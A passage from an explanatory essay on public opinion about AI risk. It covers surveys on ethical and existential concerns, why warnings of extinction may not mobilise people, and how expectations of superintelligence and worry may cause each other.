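Survey answers also suggest that people worry about AI's ethical problems and its dangers together. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence wave 2* asked Americans how far they agreed with several positions, on a scale from −3 to +3. The position focused on ethical problems averaged 1.4, and the view that AI poses a significant danger averaged 1.2. People who agreed with one tended to agree with the other. The idea that ethical problems should take precedence over "speculative" harms had less support, averaging 1.0.

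These results concern individuals, but institutions could still become distracted. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, notes that Hoes and Gilardi leave open how existential warnings affect funding, regulators' attention and the political agenda. A ministry with ten staff for AI policy can't assign all of them to both problems, even if they all worry about both.

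Concern may also fail to turn into action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced a lasting public campaign, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't picture themselves in the scenario. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. This is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi, since a message can raise someone's concern about extinction but mobilise them less than one about their job.

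### When worry comes first

Concern about AI can also change when people expect superintelligence to arrive. Someone frightened of AI may read more about it, notice each breakthrough and conclude that superintelligence is close. Another person may find the prospect so unpleasant that they prefer to believe it is far away.

A one-time survey cannot show which belief came first. If respondents who expect ASI by 2030 are more worried than those who expect it in 2080, their expectation may have caused the worry, the worry may have caused the expectation, or both may come from something else, such as working in AI or distrusting technology companies. Repeating the survey helps only a little. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that between 2021 and 2023, Americans came to see sentient AI as more threatening and to expect it sooner, but the release of ChatGPT in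 that period could easily have caused both changes.

Worried people also seek out information about AI risk, which can make the information seem to be the cause of their worry. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event on the subject at Harvard University, the audience's average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 50.5%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The questions and years differ, but the audience gave its estimates before hearing the speakers, so they cannot have caused its alarm.

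People may adopt expectations and worries together from those around them. For both sides in the project by Rosenberg and colleagues, one of the most informative signs about the future was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because a change of mind among trusted people would signal surprising new evidence. Conformity could also explain it, and a newcomer to a group that expects superintelligence by 2030 and fears it might adopt both beliefs at once.

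Widespread worry about AI can lower a person's estimate of the danger. Six of the concerned forecasters reduced their estimates during the project. Three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.
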